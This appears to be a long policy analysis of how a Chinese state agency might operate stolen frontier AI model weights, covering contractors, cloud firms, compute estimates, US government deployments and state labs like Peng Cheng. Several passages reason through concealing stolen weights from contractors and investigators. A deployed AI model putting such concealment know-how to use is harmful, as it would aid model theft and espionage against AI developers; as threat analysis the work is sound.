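A state body that rents computing power is not necessarily weak. The Pentagon's supercomputing programme also adds cloud capacity through two companies, Parallel Works and Rescale, which a defence innovation office hired in 2022 to build prototypes. After 18 months, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Parallel Works, Rescale Advance to Production Contracts*, the companies had shown that they could expand the programme's computing power without a large increase in hardware or costs.

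### Contractors' servers on a secret network

A contractor can install servers without seeing the weights. It connects the machines to the agency's isolated network, sets up the drivers and a serving engine, and runs an open-weight model to show that everything works. After its staff have left, the agency copies in the stolen files. The contractor knows how many accelerators it sold but learns little about the model from that.

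Repairs need more care because a storage drive keeps its contents when the power goes off, so it has to stay in the building. A broken accelerator can go back to the supplier, since its memory empties without power. If the agency keeps the drives, it can let a contractor maintain the machines for years without giving up the weights.

McFaul and Bresnick found that most PLA requests for chips were for machines on the buyer's own premises, and only some were for cloud computing. Units often also hire a firm to integrate language models. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. They suggest that private firms respond to market changes and adopt new technology faster than state-owned enterprises. They also infer from the size of some awards that traditional suppliers can't meet demand.

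CSET collected a wider set of 2,857 notices of AI-related awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least twice. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. This is compatible with private firms winning most of the DeepSeek integration contracts, because that work is a new and small part of military AI.

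Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, relies on both studies but overstates them slightly. He treats CSET's 338 repeat winners as if they were all the winners. Nearly three quarters of those 338 are firms without declared state ownership. He also says that Jamestown looked at hundreds of DeepSeek tenders, but Cheung and Lau mention dozens.

For a secret project, the organisations that have won several contracts matter most. About 78 percent of those in CSET's data won only one contract in two years, so the PLA has little experience with them. An agency that wanted servers for stolen weights would more likely go to a state institute that has handled classified work for decades.

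The history of Shanxi 100 Trust, the supplier of Huawei-based servers discussed earlier, supports that view. The company is eligible for classified projects and won one of the biggest DeepSeek-related contracts. Sun reports that it also says Xi Jinping has reviewed its products three times. Yet in February 2026, the Cyberspace Force's procurement department announced that the company had submitted falsified material in a bid and banned it from all military procurement for a year. The Cyberspace Force would be among the most likely operators of a stolen model, and the supplier it banned had already passed the army's checks.

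Sun explains that a small firm that wins by promising fast delivery is tempted to overstate what it can do. He adds that the purge of more than 100 senior officers, many of them over corrupt procurement, has damaged the bodies that used to vet suppliers. The company's earlier servers may have worked despite the falsified bid, and the ban shows that somebody checked the bid. Still, a buyer with few engineers of its own would struggle to tell a capable contractor from one that only writes good bids.

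The company has 266 employees, about three quarters as many people as the Hoover Institution counted on DeepSeek's papers. Installing DeepSeek for a military customer means choosing a published model, fitting it to the hardware and connecting it to the customer's documents and software. Sun argues that contractors compete on how quickly they can do this because everyone can download the same models. This work doesn't require recovering an unknown model design. If the thieves had only the weights, the agency would have to bring the contractor back and show it the files, and the contractor probably couldn't help.

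### Contractors that supply the model as well

Some contractors deliver a finished system that includes the model. Haver profiles two such contractors that probably supply the PLA with generative AI for intelligence work. DataExa, founded in 2014, sells what it calls China's first military large model, Tianji, and lists the Cyberspace Force's predecessor among its customers. A company video indicates that Tianji's intelligence chatbot runs on ChatGLM, an open model family from Zhipu and Tsinghua University.

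TRS, founded in 1993, sells a model for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news and social media. According to its 2024 annual report, TRS built it on a DeepSeek model, and its customers include several defence departments, the PLA's National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. The last of these has its own large computers and many researchers, so its purchase suggests that convenience is often reason enough to hire a contractor.

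TRS earned 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) from open-source intelligence that year and says it gained 90 defence customers. Even if all of that revenue had come from the new customers, they would have paid an average of about 280,000 yuan each, a little more than the price C4ADS found for a single restricted chip. TRS evidently sells most of them software and data rather than large servers. The list of customers doesn't show whether the model runs on their machines or on the company's.

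Haver warns that firms selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work. Her procurement evidence is weaker than their claims. She found more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in military and defence-industry documents by late May 2025, some of them repeats, but only three likely purchases or attempted purchases of generative AI for intelligence. In one, from April 2025, the buyer did not mind who ran the model and asked for services that included collecting and translating web content, answering questions and writing reports with a large model.

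Public material is the easiest kind of intelligence to outsource, because contractors can see all of it without a clearance, while a stolen model is among the hardest. DataExa and TRS could still build search tools and report templates around a stolen model without holding the weights, if the agency ran the model on its own network and let the contractor's program send it questions. Serving engines such as vLLM use the same request format for every model, so the contractor wouldn't need to know which one was answering. This is probably the most useful help Chinese defence contractors could give an agency with stolen weights, though the agency would still have to do the harder work of running the model.

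### Showing engineers the design but not the numbers

Engineers porting a model to new chips need to know its architecture, but they can do most of the work without its weights, because a kernel multiplies random numbers as fast as real ones. vLLM, for example, can fill a model with random values so that developers can test its speed without downloading the weights. An agency could give a company's engineers the architecture and random numbers of the right shape, then load the real weights itself once they had finished.

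The engineers could also check their kernels for errors by running each one on random input and comparing the result with that of a slow routine known to be right. But they would miss errors that appear only with real values, for example when a number grows too large for the format that stores it. They also couldn't divide the experts well among the chips, because the choice of experts depends on the weights, and a model filled with random numbers doesn't show which experts are busiest. The agency would need someone who could fix the remaining errors and divide the experts after the company's staff had gone.

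Giving contractors the model's design but not its weights protects the weights better than it hides the theft. An engineer who sees an unfamiliar design of frontier size will wonder where it came from, though the agency could say that a state laboratory had trained the model. If the thieves took no code, someone with access to the real weights would have to work out the design before the agency could hand it over.

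### How American agencies get their models

The United States spends far more on its armed forces and intelligence agencies than China does, by official figures, and it has the world's leading AI companies. If rich agencies with good access to chips still depended on companies to run frontier models, we might expect poorer agencies to do the same.

The main American arrangement is the sealed cloud region, a group of data centres that a company owns and runs for government customers and that has no connection to the internet. Microsoft launched its top-secret region with more than 60 services. Before agencies could use it, Microsoft had to meet two intelligence-community directives, one on approving computer systems and one on the buildings that house secret material.

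In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, into an air-gapped cloud region for US intelligence agencies. Fortune (2024) quoted an executive's claim that no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before. Microsoft had spent 18 months on the project, including overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa (McKay, *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*). The Pentagon still had to accredit the service before its staff could use it (DefenseScoop, *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024). Microsoft supplied the chips and the staff and kept custody of the weights, so the agencies learned no more about the model than an ordinary customer would.

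Anthropic followed in June 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. Its relationship with the Pentagon later broke down because Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and removed its products from national security systems, according to *Perilous Surrender*, a Savage Minds newsletter article that is hostile to the Pentagon's use of AI. Anthropic has challenged the ban with mixed results.

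For unclassified work, the Pentagon launched the GenAI.mil portal in December 2025, at first with Google's Gemini. The portal had almost 1.7 million users in July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That version of ChatGPT had already gone through months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). For classified networks, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle (ExecutiveGov, *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*).

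Military staff build on top of these models. A Pentagon task force sends small teams to work with units, and MeriTalk reports that one team, working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, built an agent that cut the time for a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The figure comes from the team's leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick. His people used GenAI.mil and two other existing platforms, so their success is weak evidence that the Army could run a model itself.

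### The exception at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, comes closest to being an American agency that runs a frontier model on its own hardware. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's Nvidia-powered supercomputer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network that year. By 28 August it was running OpenAI's o3 there for researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Vox says the computers process data from nuclear weapons tests.

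The government owns the chips that run o3 at Los Alamos, but at least some of the staff involved worked for the companies. OpenAI said it would deploy the model with Microsoft and that its own researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. A private consortium runs Los Alamos under contract to the Department of Energy, so the laboratory's staff are not civil servants. Nobody has published who keeps o3 running from day to day or whether laboratory staff can read its weights.

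No American agency is publicly known to have run a closed frontier model on its own machines with only its own staff. A secret agency might do so without disclosing it, but the developer would still have to hand over the weights.

### Why the comparison fails for stolen weights

The American agencies don't lack chips. Fran, the Army supercomputer, came with 32 nodes of four H200s, whose combined 18 TB of memory can hold five copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at 8 bits. If all 1.7 million GenAI.mil users chatted every day, they would need about 25 to 100 nodes by the estimates in the section on accelerators, which would be a small purchase for the Pentagon. The agencies depend on companies mainly because the companies sell access and keep the weights. A thief already has the weights, so American practice is poor evidence that an intelligence service couldn't run a stolen model by itself.

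Two American deployments give some evidence of the time and support needed to install a frontier model. Microsoft needed 18 months to put GPT-4 on an isolated network, although it was OpenAI's closest partner and owned the machines. At Los Alamos, seven months passed between the agreement and the announcement that o3 was running, and the developer helped throughout. Some of that time went on approvals and on moving a supercomputer to another network, and a Chinese leadership in a hurry could shorten those steps. But a seven-month delay would use up nearly all the advantage of a model stolen on its release day.

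The companies also supply working code, fix faults, and replace old models with new ones, none of which a thief can buy. OpenAI's January announcement named o1 as a candidate for Los Alamos, and by August the laboratory had o3. If stolen weights produce nonsense after a driver update, the thief can't call anyone who knows the model, and can get a newer model only by stealing again.

A sealed cloud protects the government's questions and documents, and the company that runs it already owns or licenses the model. A state body running stolen weights on rented machines would also have to keep the model secret from the company operating them. An American company has every reason to protect its own weights, but a Chinese cloud company would be holding a rival's best model and could profit from studying it.

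The dispute with Anthropic points to one advantage of theft. An agency that uses a company's model must accept the company's limits or lose the model. A thief that keeps the weights on its own machines can't lose access that way, but the advantage shrinks the more control others have over the machines. For a trial or a small unit service, a contractor's servers on a closed network preserve the advantage at little cost, if the thieves also stole the code or have someone who can rebuild it.

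## Handing the weights to a company with its own cloud

An agency that keeps a stolen model to itself has to find machines within a few months, whereas Costello estimates that the PLA needed a year to adapt its buying to export controls. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei already run data centres full of accelerators, and they employ engineers who have trained large models and others who keep them running for customers. Baidu and a few other firms have the same resources on a smaller scale. According to the argument that a shortage of machines and engineers forces a handoff, an agency in a hurry would have to give the weights to one of these companies and let it run the model for the state.

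The argument holds only if the agency needs more machines than it can gather in time and a company has enough to spare. An agency can buy the few nodes needed for a trial, so the argument applies to large unit services, mass service and further training, which need from about ninety nodes to well over a thousand.

### What the companies have

The companies don't publish how many accelerators they own, so the best evidence comes from estimates for the whole country. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up every source of chips its writer could trace. It converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

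| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 2.0 million | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | Unknown | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 2.4 million | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | Unknown | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The total is about 2.8 million, though the writer trusts it only to within a factor of ten. The next day a second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing China's models need and got almost the same number, using a method he considered less precise. ServerNews reports that by October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had put the total at 4.6 million, including 1 million rented abroad.

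Excluding rented computing power, China had 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home by ChinaTalk's April count and 3.6 million by the institute's October count. Huawei's production between the two counts explains some of the gap, and different methods probably explain the rest.

Even the lower figure of 1.8 million is far more than a thief needs. Mistral's training cluster has 3,800 Blackwell accelerators, equal to about 9,500 H100s if each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5, the ratio ChinaTalk uses for the B200. That is half a percent of the lower figure, so a company with a twentieth of the domestic total could run nine such clusters at once. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably hold more than a twentieth between them, since Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the three are thought to have built large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips.

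H100-equivalents also understate a fleet's capacity for serving a model rather than training one. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 but is arguably the better chip for inference because of its fast memory, according to ChinaTalk. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. After adjusting for the H20's memory being half as fast as a B200's, about 2 percent of them would be enough to serve ten million chat users a day with a model three times the size of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

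### Capacity that a thief would have to avoid

Some of the best machines that Chinese companies use are in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that capacity rented abroad makes up a fifth of China's total computing power, but a third of the capacity that could train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100s' worth. The article also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories must have rented those chips or obtained smuggled ones.

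Stolen weights would be badly exposed on rented servers abroad. The operator's staff could copy them, and American investigators closely watch operators that serve Chinese customers. Commerce Department agents and Singapore's police carried out on-site checks at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed, which denies illegally diverting chips to China, has also hired an American law firm to inventory all its processors. An investigator inspecting the chips could find the stolen model running on them.

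Washington has since made renting harder. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that took effect three days later. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a supplier of advanced chips to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is the government's measure of a chip's arithmetic speed, weighted by the precision of the numbers. The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

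The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s. A thousand agents on H200s would need 714, so the rule would not stop a Chinese front company from renting enough machines for a unit service. But a supplier must now ask who the data centre's customers are, which a spy service would want to avoid, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

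Hiring a foreign company to do the training doesn't avoid the rule either. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also required when rented machines above the limit train or supply models for Chinese companies. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will decide case by case.

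ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. It also notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, a gap it expects the government to close. Nvidia told operators in early November, before the rule came out, that at least 51 percent of their business must come from customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Chinese companies expected tighter controls. Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three unnamed people who described a major cloud provider's internal talks about securing capacity abroad, and traders in China stockpiling restricted chips.

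The curbs could make a stolen model more valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind the frontier. The stolen model in the earlier example would then keep its advantage for five months instead of three. That would give an agency more time to find its own machines, which weakens the case for handing the weights to a company. But companies that lose their rented machines will need their domestic ones for their own work, so they would have less capacity to offer the state.

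### What Chinese factories add

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese maker of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship.

About half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, whose slower memory suits them to processing prompts. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs. Only about 320,000 are 950DTs, which Huawei designed for generating answers and did not plan to release until the last quarter of the year. A state that wanted these newest chips to run a stolen model in late 2026 would be competing for the smallest part of Huawei's output.

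A shortage of memory limits how many accelerators Huawei can make. Fast accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and China still makes little of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, has started making a generation of this memory that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

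The other chipmakers are much smaller than Huawei. By ChinaTalk's April count, total sales since launch were about 470,000 accelerators for Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, 200,000 for Baidu's Kunlunxin and 170,000 for Cambricon. Most are weak chips, so together they equal about 140,000 H100s, less than a sixth of Huawei's production for 2026 alone. The three firms' output for 2026 is uncertain.

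Weak chips matter less for inference than their H100-equivalent ratings suggest. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and at those prices the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Software is a bigger difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware. Engineers at Chinese companies therefore have most of their experience with the Nvidia chips that are now hardest to get. A company that ran a stolen American model on T-Head or Cambricon chips would also have to port it to another platform, one with far fewer users than Huawei's.

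The Institute for Progress expects China's total to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. It made that forecast before the November rule. If China lost all the rented capacity, it would still have 6 million, more than it has today, although the institute assumes that smuggling and legal imports continue.

### Whose work a stolen model would displace

The companies say they have no spare machines. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts the company will train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said its shortage could get worse over the next two years and that it will increasingly train its Qwen models on T-Head chips. Both men were explaining the effects of American curbs to investors, who would notice if the shortage had been invented.

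Small jobs would still cost a company little. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, renting the 720 H200s in ninety nodes for three months would cost about $3 million. At SemiAnalysis' price for a B200, a ten-day training run on 3,800 Blackwell accelerators would cost about $2.4 million. Chinese prices are probably higher because of the shortage. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) puts the black-market price of a rack of B300s at $2.8 million. Even at ten times the rental prices, a state could easily pay the company for its losses.

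Serving a hacking unit at night might not displace any of the company's customers. DeepSeek's service in early 2025 used 278 nodes at its busiest and 227 on average, so an operator that kept its peak number of machines all day would have about 50 idle on average. The unit could leave its agents working while the company's customers sleep. But the company would have to load the stolen model onto its machines every evening and clear it off by morning, and its administrators would notice.

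By contrast, running 200,000 agents for a large part of the armed forces would take 140,000 or more H200s, at least three times the highest estimate for a chatbot on ByteDance's scale. A company could free that many chips only by rationing a product that hundreds of millions of people use, or by stopping work on its next model. Far fewer Blackwell accelerators would do the same work, but China can't legally import them.

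Beijing could also decide which organisations give up machines. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that China is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool capacity across public and private data centres, though it also finds that the state allocates AI chips to companies inefficiently. Strider (2025), a press release from an American intelligence firm, reports 207 AI data centres owned by Chinese organisations, 106 of them operating. Of the 856 organisations involved in building such centres, 88 had a documented tie to the PLA, the arms industry or a body under American sanctions. Strider infers that China intended the building programme to serve the military from the start. The evidence for that is weak, because only about a tenth of the organisations had a tie, and a tie may be as loose as appearing on the same sanctions list. The figures do show that many Chinese data centres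 already belong to organisations used to working with the defence sector.

If the state can reassign machines, it can move them to the agency that holds the weights and leave the weights there. Huawei says it has put more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems into operation, ServerNews reports. Each connects up to 384 Ascend 910C chips with 128 GB of memory apiece, about 49 TB in all, enough for 17 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at 8 bits. Judging by memory bandwidth, three of these systems would match the 714 H200s that a thousand agents need. Taking three systems out of a thousand would affect only a few cloud customers. The agency would still need Huawei's engineers to get an unfamiliar model running on the systems.

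So a shortage of machines forces a state body to hand over the weights mainly for serving agents to many users and for long training runs. The companies, meanwhile, have a growing reason to want the weights. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that limits on renting abroad will hurt most in pretraining, the long first stage that produces a model's basic abilities. A finished American model would let a company skip that stage, and would be worth more to Tencent or Alibaba now than when they could rent Blackwell clusters in Malaysia.

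A company would take a considerable risk by accepting stolen weights. If it rents machines abroad, American officials must now approve licences for the machines' owners, and they would be very unlikely to do so for a company caught with stolen weights. Its foreign customers might leave too. Chinese firms usually publish their best models, but if the company published one built from the stolen model, outsiders might recognise it. DePue's analysis suggests that a published model can reveal even what chips its developer used. The company would probably have to keep the model closed, which would make it harder to profit from.

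Huawei has less to lose because it has been on Washington's trade blacklist since 2019, but it doesn't have a leading AI laboratory. Alibaba has strong models and a large cloud, but Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says it relies more heavily than some rivals on data centres abroad. DeepSeek and Huawei together may be the best equipped to run a stolen model, since they have already moved one frontier-size model to Ascend chips and serve customers on them.

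### Laboratories that would have to borrow machines

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu train some of China's best models, but none of them has a cloud business like Alibaba's. They have the kind of engineers a thief lacks most, which makes them attractive for recovering a stolen model's design or improving it. However, they depend much more than Alibaba on others for computing power, so giving the weights to one of them could put the weights in the custody of both the laboratory and the company that supplies its computing power.

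Moonshot is the clearest case of a company without computing power to spare. After it released Kimi K3, it came close to its server limit and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, a report by the consultancy Creative Strategies. Triolo counts Moonshot among the firms that rely more heavily on overseas data centres. Someone familiar with its operations told Lin that if Moonshot lost all access to those data centres, its major releases might come more than a year apart instead of every six months. A company in that position could hardly run a second large model for the state unless the state also supplied the machines.

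Zhipu has similar trouble. It was due to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but one of Reuters' sources said the new American rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. World Journal reports, citing research by the Houston intelligence firm Tesari, that Zhipu seems to train its models largely on Nvidia chips and may reach them through Chinese cloud companies. Tesari used Chinese company registration data to trace Zhipu's ties to one of them, Capital Online. Zhipu said in its December 2025 prospectus that it had bought no Nvidia chips subject to American export controls since August 2023. Both accounts can be true if Zhipu rents the chips.

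DeepSeek is better off than the other two. The machines that ran its service in early 2025 would be enough to run a stolen model in unit service or a modest mass service. It is also further along in moving to Huawei's chips, so the November rule threatens it less. Hindustan Times still groups it with the smaller companies whose outlook is much worse than the giants', because it has no other large business to support it. Ivan Su, an analyst at the financial firm Morningstar, calls stalling an "existential risk" for such companies.

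A firm that fears for its survival may be more willing to accept a stolen model and easier for the state to win over with subsidised computing. It may also be more tempted to use the model in its own products, against the agency's wishes.

### The visits to Zhipu

The nearest thing to public evidence of a link between a military hacking unit and an AI company concerns Zhipu. World Journal reports that in November 2026 the House Select Committee on China published findings that people linked to such a unit in the Chinese military had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. The visits were a side issue in the inquiry. The committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which the chairmen of two House committees released on 20 November, focused on Chinese open-weight models in American companies' products.

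World Journal doesn't report when the visits took place, whom the visitors met or what they wanted. The visits may have had an ordinary business reason, since the PLA had asked in October 2024 for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, and software buyers visit their suppliers. But anyone can download GLM without going to Beijing, so repeat visitors probably wanted more than the published files, perhaps technical support, a special version or early access to a new model. In each case, Zhipu would have been helping the military. Nothing in the account suggests that the military brought Zhipu a model, or that anyone had stolen one.

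Other reports connect Zhipu to the security services more loosely. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* describes a 2.94 million yuan (about $410,000) project to analyse social media, spot events and map links between people. The project ran from 2018 to 2021, and four of Zhipu's founders took part. One of its two funders was the China General Technology Research Institute. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's security service, accused the institute of existing mainly to pay for academic research that improves the MSS's ability to spy.

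MI5's alert didn't mention Zhipu, and it is unclear what the founders knew about the funder. China's embassy in Britain called the allegations against the institute baseless. The sum is small, and the other funder was China's ordinary science foundation. But if the MSS paid for the work, it knew some of Zhipu's founders years before the company became prominent.

American officials also suspect that hackers used Zhipu's models in recent break-ins. According to World Journal, investigators suspect that a tool called Artex was used to attack an unclassified network shared by the CIA and other agencies, and a public FBI alert lists Zhipu's models among several that Artex uses. Because anyone can download those models for free, their use is not evidence that the company knew.

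If the state gave Zhipu stolen weights, a shortage of machines at the agency would be a poor explanation, because Zhipu is short of machines too. Zhipu's skill with large models and its existing contacts would be better reasons. Personal and institutional ties might then determine which company receives the model, and it might not be the one with the most chips.

### The handoff in AI 2027

The best-known story of a stolen model passing to a Chinese company is AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. In it, China's leadership commits to a national AI effort in mid-2026, gathers the country's leading researchers around a company called DeepCent, and starts building a secure zone with a giant data centre next to the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that is good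 at AI research, from DeepCent's American rival, OpenBrain. DeepCent then uses the model to speed up its own work.

In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The DeepCent-led group uses nearly half of China's computing power, and the new zone receives more than 80 percent of new chips.

The lag was a good guess. In 2026, most estimates put Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, at least until the November rule. The total is also close to some estimates. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are 14 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated the leading chip designers had produced worldwide. Without the machines abroad, China's share falls to 9 percent. If the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, as the Institute for Progress estimates for training, China's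 share can't be more than about 6 percent.

In 2025, a contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion, argued that AI 2027's computing forecast looked unserious because it left out Huawei's new 384-chip system. Another replied that Huawei announced the system a week after AI 2027 came out, and that designing it didn't show how many China could make. Both had a point. Huawei has since installed many of these systems, but Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show that memory keeps Huawei's total output far below Nvidia's.

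The evidence so far doesn't support the scenario's assumption about concentration. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance keep their own stockpiles and compete for domestic chips, and in early November 2026 Chinese firms were separately trying to reserve machines abroad. Beijing has limited the travel of leading AI researchers, which is a mild version of moving them to a guarded site, but there is no public evidence that it is merging their employers.

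A much smaller concentration might be enough. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give at least one laboratory enough chips to match the Americans. It also argues that China has access to enough for training runs on the scale of the leading American ones, about 100,000 chips. It estimates that China had 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, so one such cluster would take about 2 percent of them, far less than the half used by DeepCent's group.

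The theft in AI 2027 also differs from the one in the shortage argument. The spies steal Agent-2 for DeepCent because China's leadership has already chosen the company to lead the national effort, not because the spies lack machines. Running many copies of a model on AI research around the clock, and testing their ideas, also takes far more computing power than any cyber unit would use. If China's leaders wanted stolen weights for that purpose, they would probably hand them to a company even if the MSS owned thousands of accelerators, because the work would need a laboratory's researchers and training code as well as its chips.

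## State laboratories and military universities as operators

A company like Alibaba could lose foreign customers and the machines it rents abroad if it took stolen weights. State laboratories and military universities would risk much less. Some of them own large computers, and a few have trained language models. If one of them could run a stolen model well, a spy service short of chips or engineers would not need a company.

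### Peng Cheng Lab

Peng Cheng Lab opened in Shenzhen in March 2018 and works on communications networks, cybersecurity and AI. *Joint Recruitment*, a job advertisement from Peking University Shenzhen Graduate School, describes it as a national research institution approved by the central leadership. *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a commentary from the Berlin think tank MERICS, classes it as a "new type" of research institution. The term usually means a government-funded laboratory that can hire people and work with companies more freely than a university can. The US Commerce Department put the lab on the Entity List because it thought the lab's work was likely to support military-civil fusion.

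The lab calls its AI computers Cloud Brain. The first, from 2019, used Nvidia chips, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. The lab switched to Huawei chips for the second. Shenzhen Government Online described a plan to install four of Huawei's Atlas 900 clusters. The lab's director, Gao Wen (2020), put the total at 4,096 Ascend 910 processors in *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System*. Each can do 256 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so together they reach about 1,050 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second), slightly above the lab's target of 1,000.

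The Ascend 910 is an old chip, with 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about 1.2 TB a second. But Cloud Brain II's 4,096 chips together have 131 TB of memory and can read about 4,900 TB a second. The 714 H200s needed for a thousand agents have about 100 TB and read 3,400 TB a second. In theory, Cloud Brain II could therefore serve about 1,400 agents.

The real number would be much lower. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would fill eleven servers at 8 bits, and the chips would spend a lot of their time exchanging data over the network. The plugin that adapts vLLM to Ascend supports no training chip older than the 910B, so the lab's engineers would have to write much of the serving software themselves. Further training would also be slow, because the machine has about a ninth of the peak arithmetic speed of Mistral's cluster. The ten-day run described in the section on accelerators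 would take about three months.

In November 2023 Gao announced a third machine that would use Huawei's newer Ascend 910C and reach up to 16,000 petaflops, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). A 910C does about 0.8 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so the plan implies about 20,000 chips. Based on their memory bandwidth, these chips could serve about 19,000 agents. Their combined peak speed would also exceed that of the cluster Mistral used to train Large 4.

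It is unclear how much of Cloud Brain III exists. China Economic Review reported that the lab expected to open it between late 2024 and early 2025. According to LabIndex's *PCL*, a weak source from an anonymous online directory, the lab was still expanding it in early 2026. A tenth of the planned chips would be enough to run a thousand agents, so even an unfinished machine might be the best that any civilian state laboratory could offer for running stolen weights.

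The lab has worked on large language models for years, mostly with companies. In 2021 it helped Huawei build PanGu-α, which had up to 200 billion parameters, and helped Baidu build ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion. Both were larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 but less than a tenth the size of Kimi K3. According to MindSpore's *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team*, the lab and Huawei also published PCL-L and PCL-G, which were built on MindSpore, Huawei's training framework. Tian Yonghong, who directed the lab's Cloud Brain research, expected Cloud Brain II to run into further difficulties and was counting on the joint team to solve them. Huawei's staff therefore probably know the machine as well as the lab does, so it would be hard to hide a project on it from them.

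According to LabIndex, the lab also leads the China Computing Net, a project that connects computing centres across the country so that users can run jobs wherever machines are free. This gives its engineers practice in managing many sites. But running a stolen model at another centre would mean copying the weights there. To keep the weights to itself, the lab would have to disconnect part of Cloud Brain from the network, and other users might notice that they had fewer machines.

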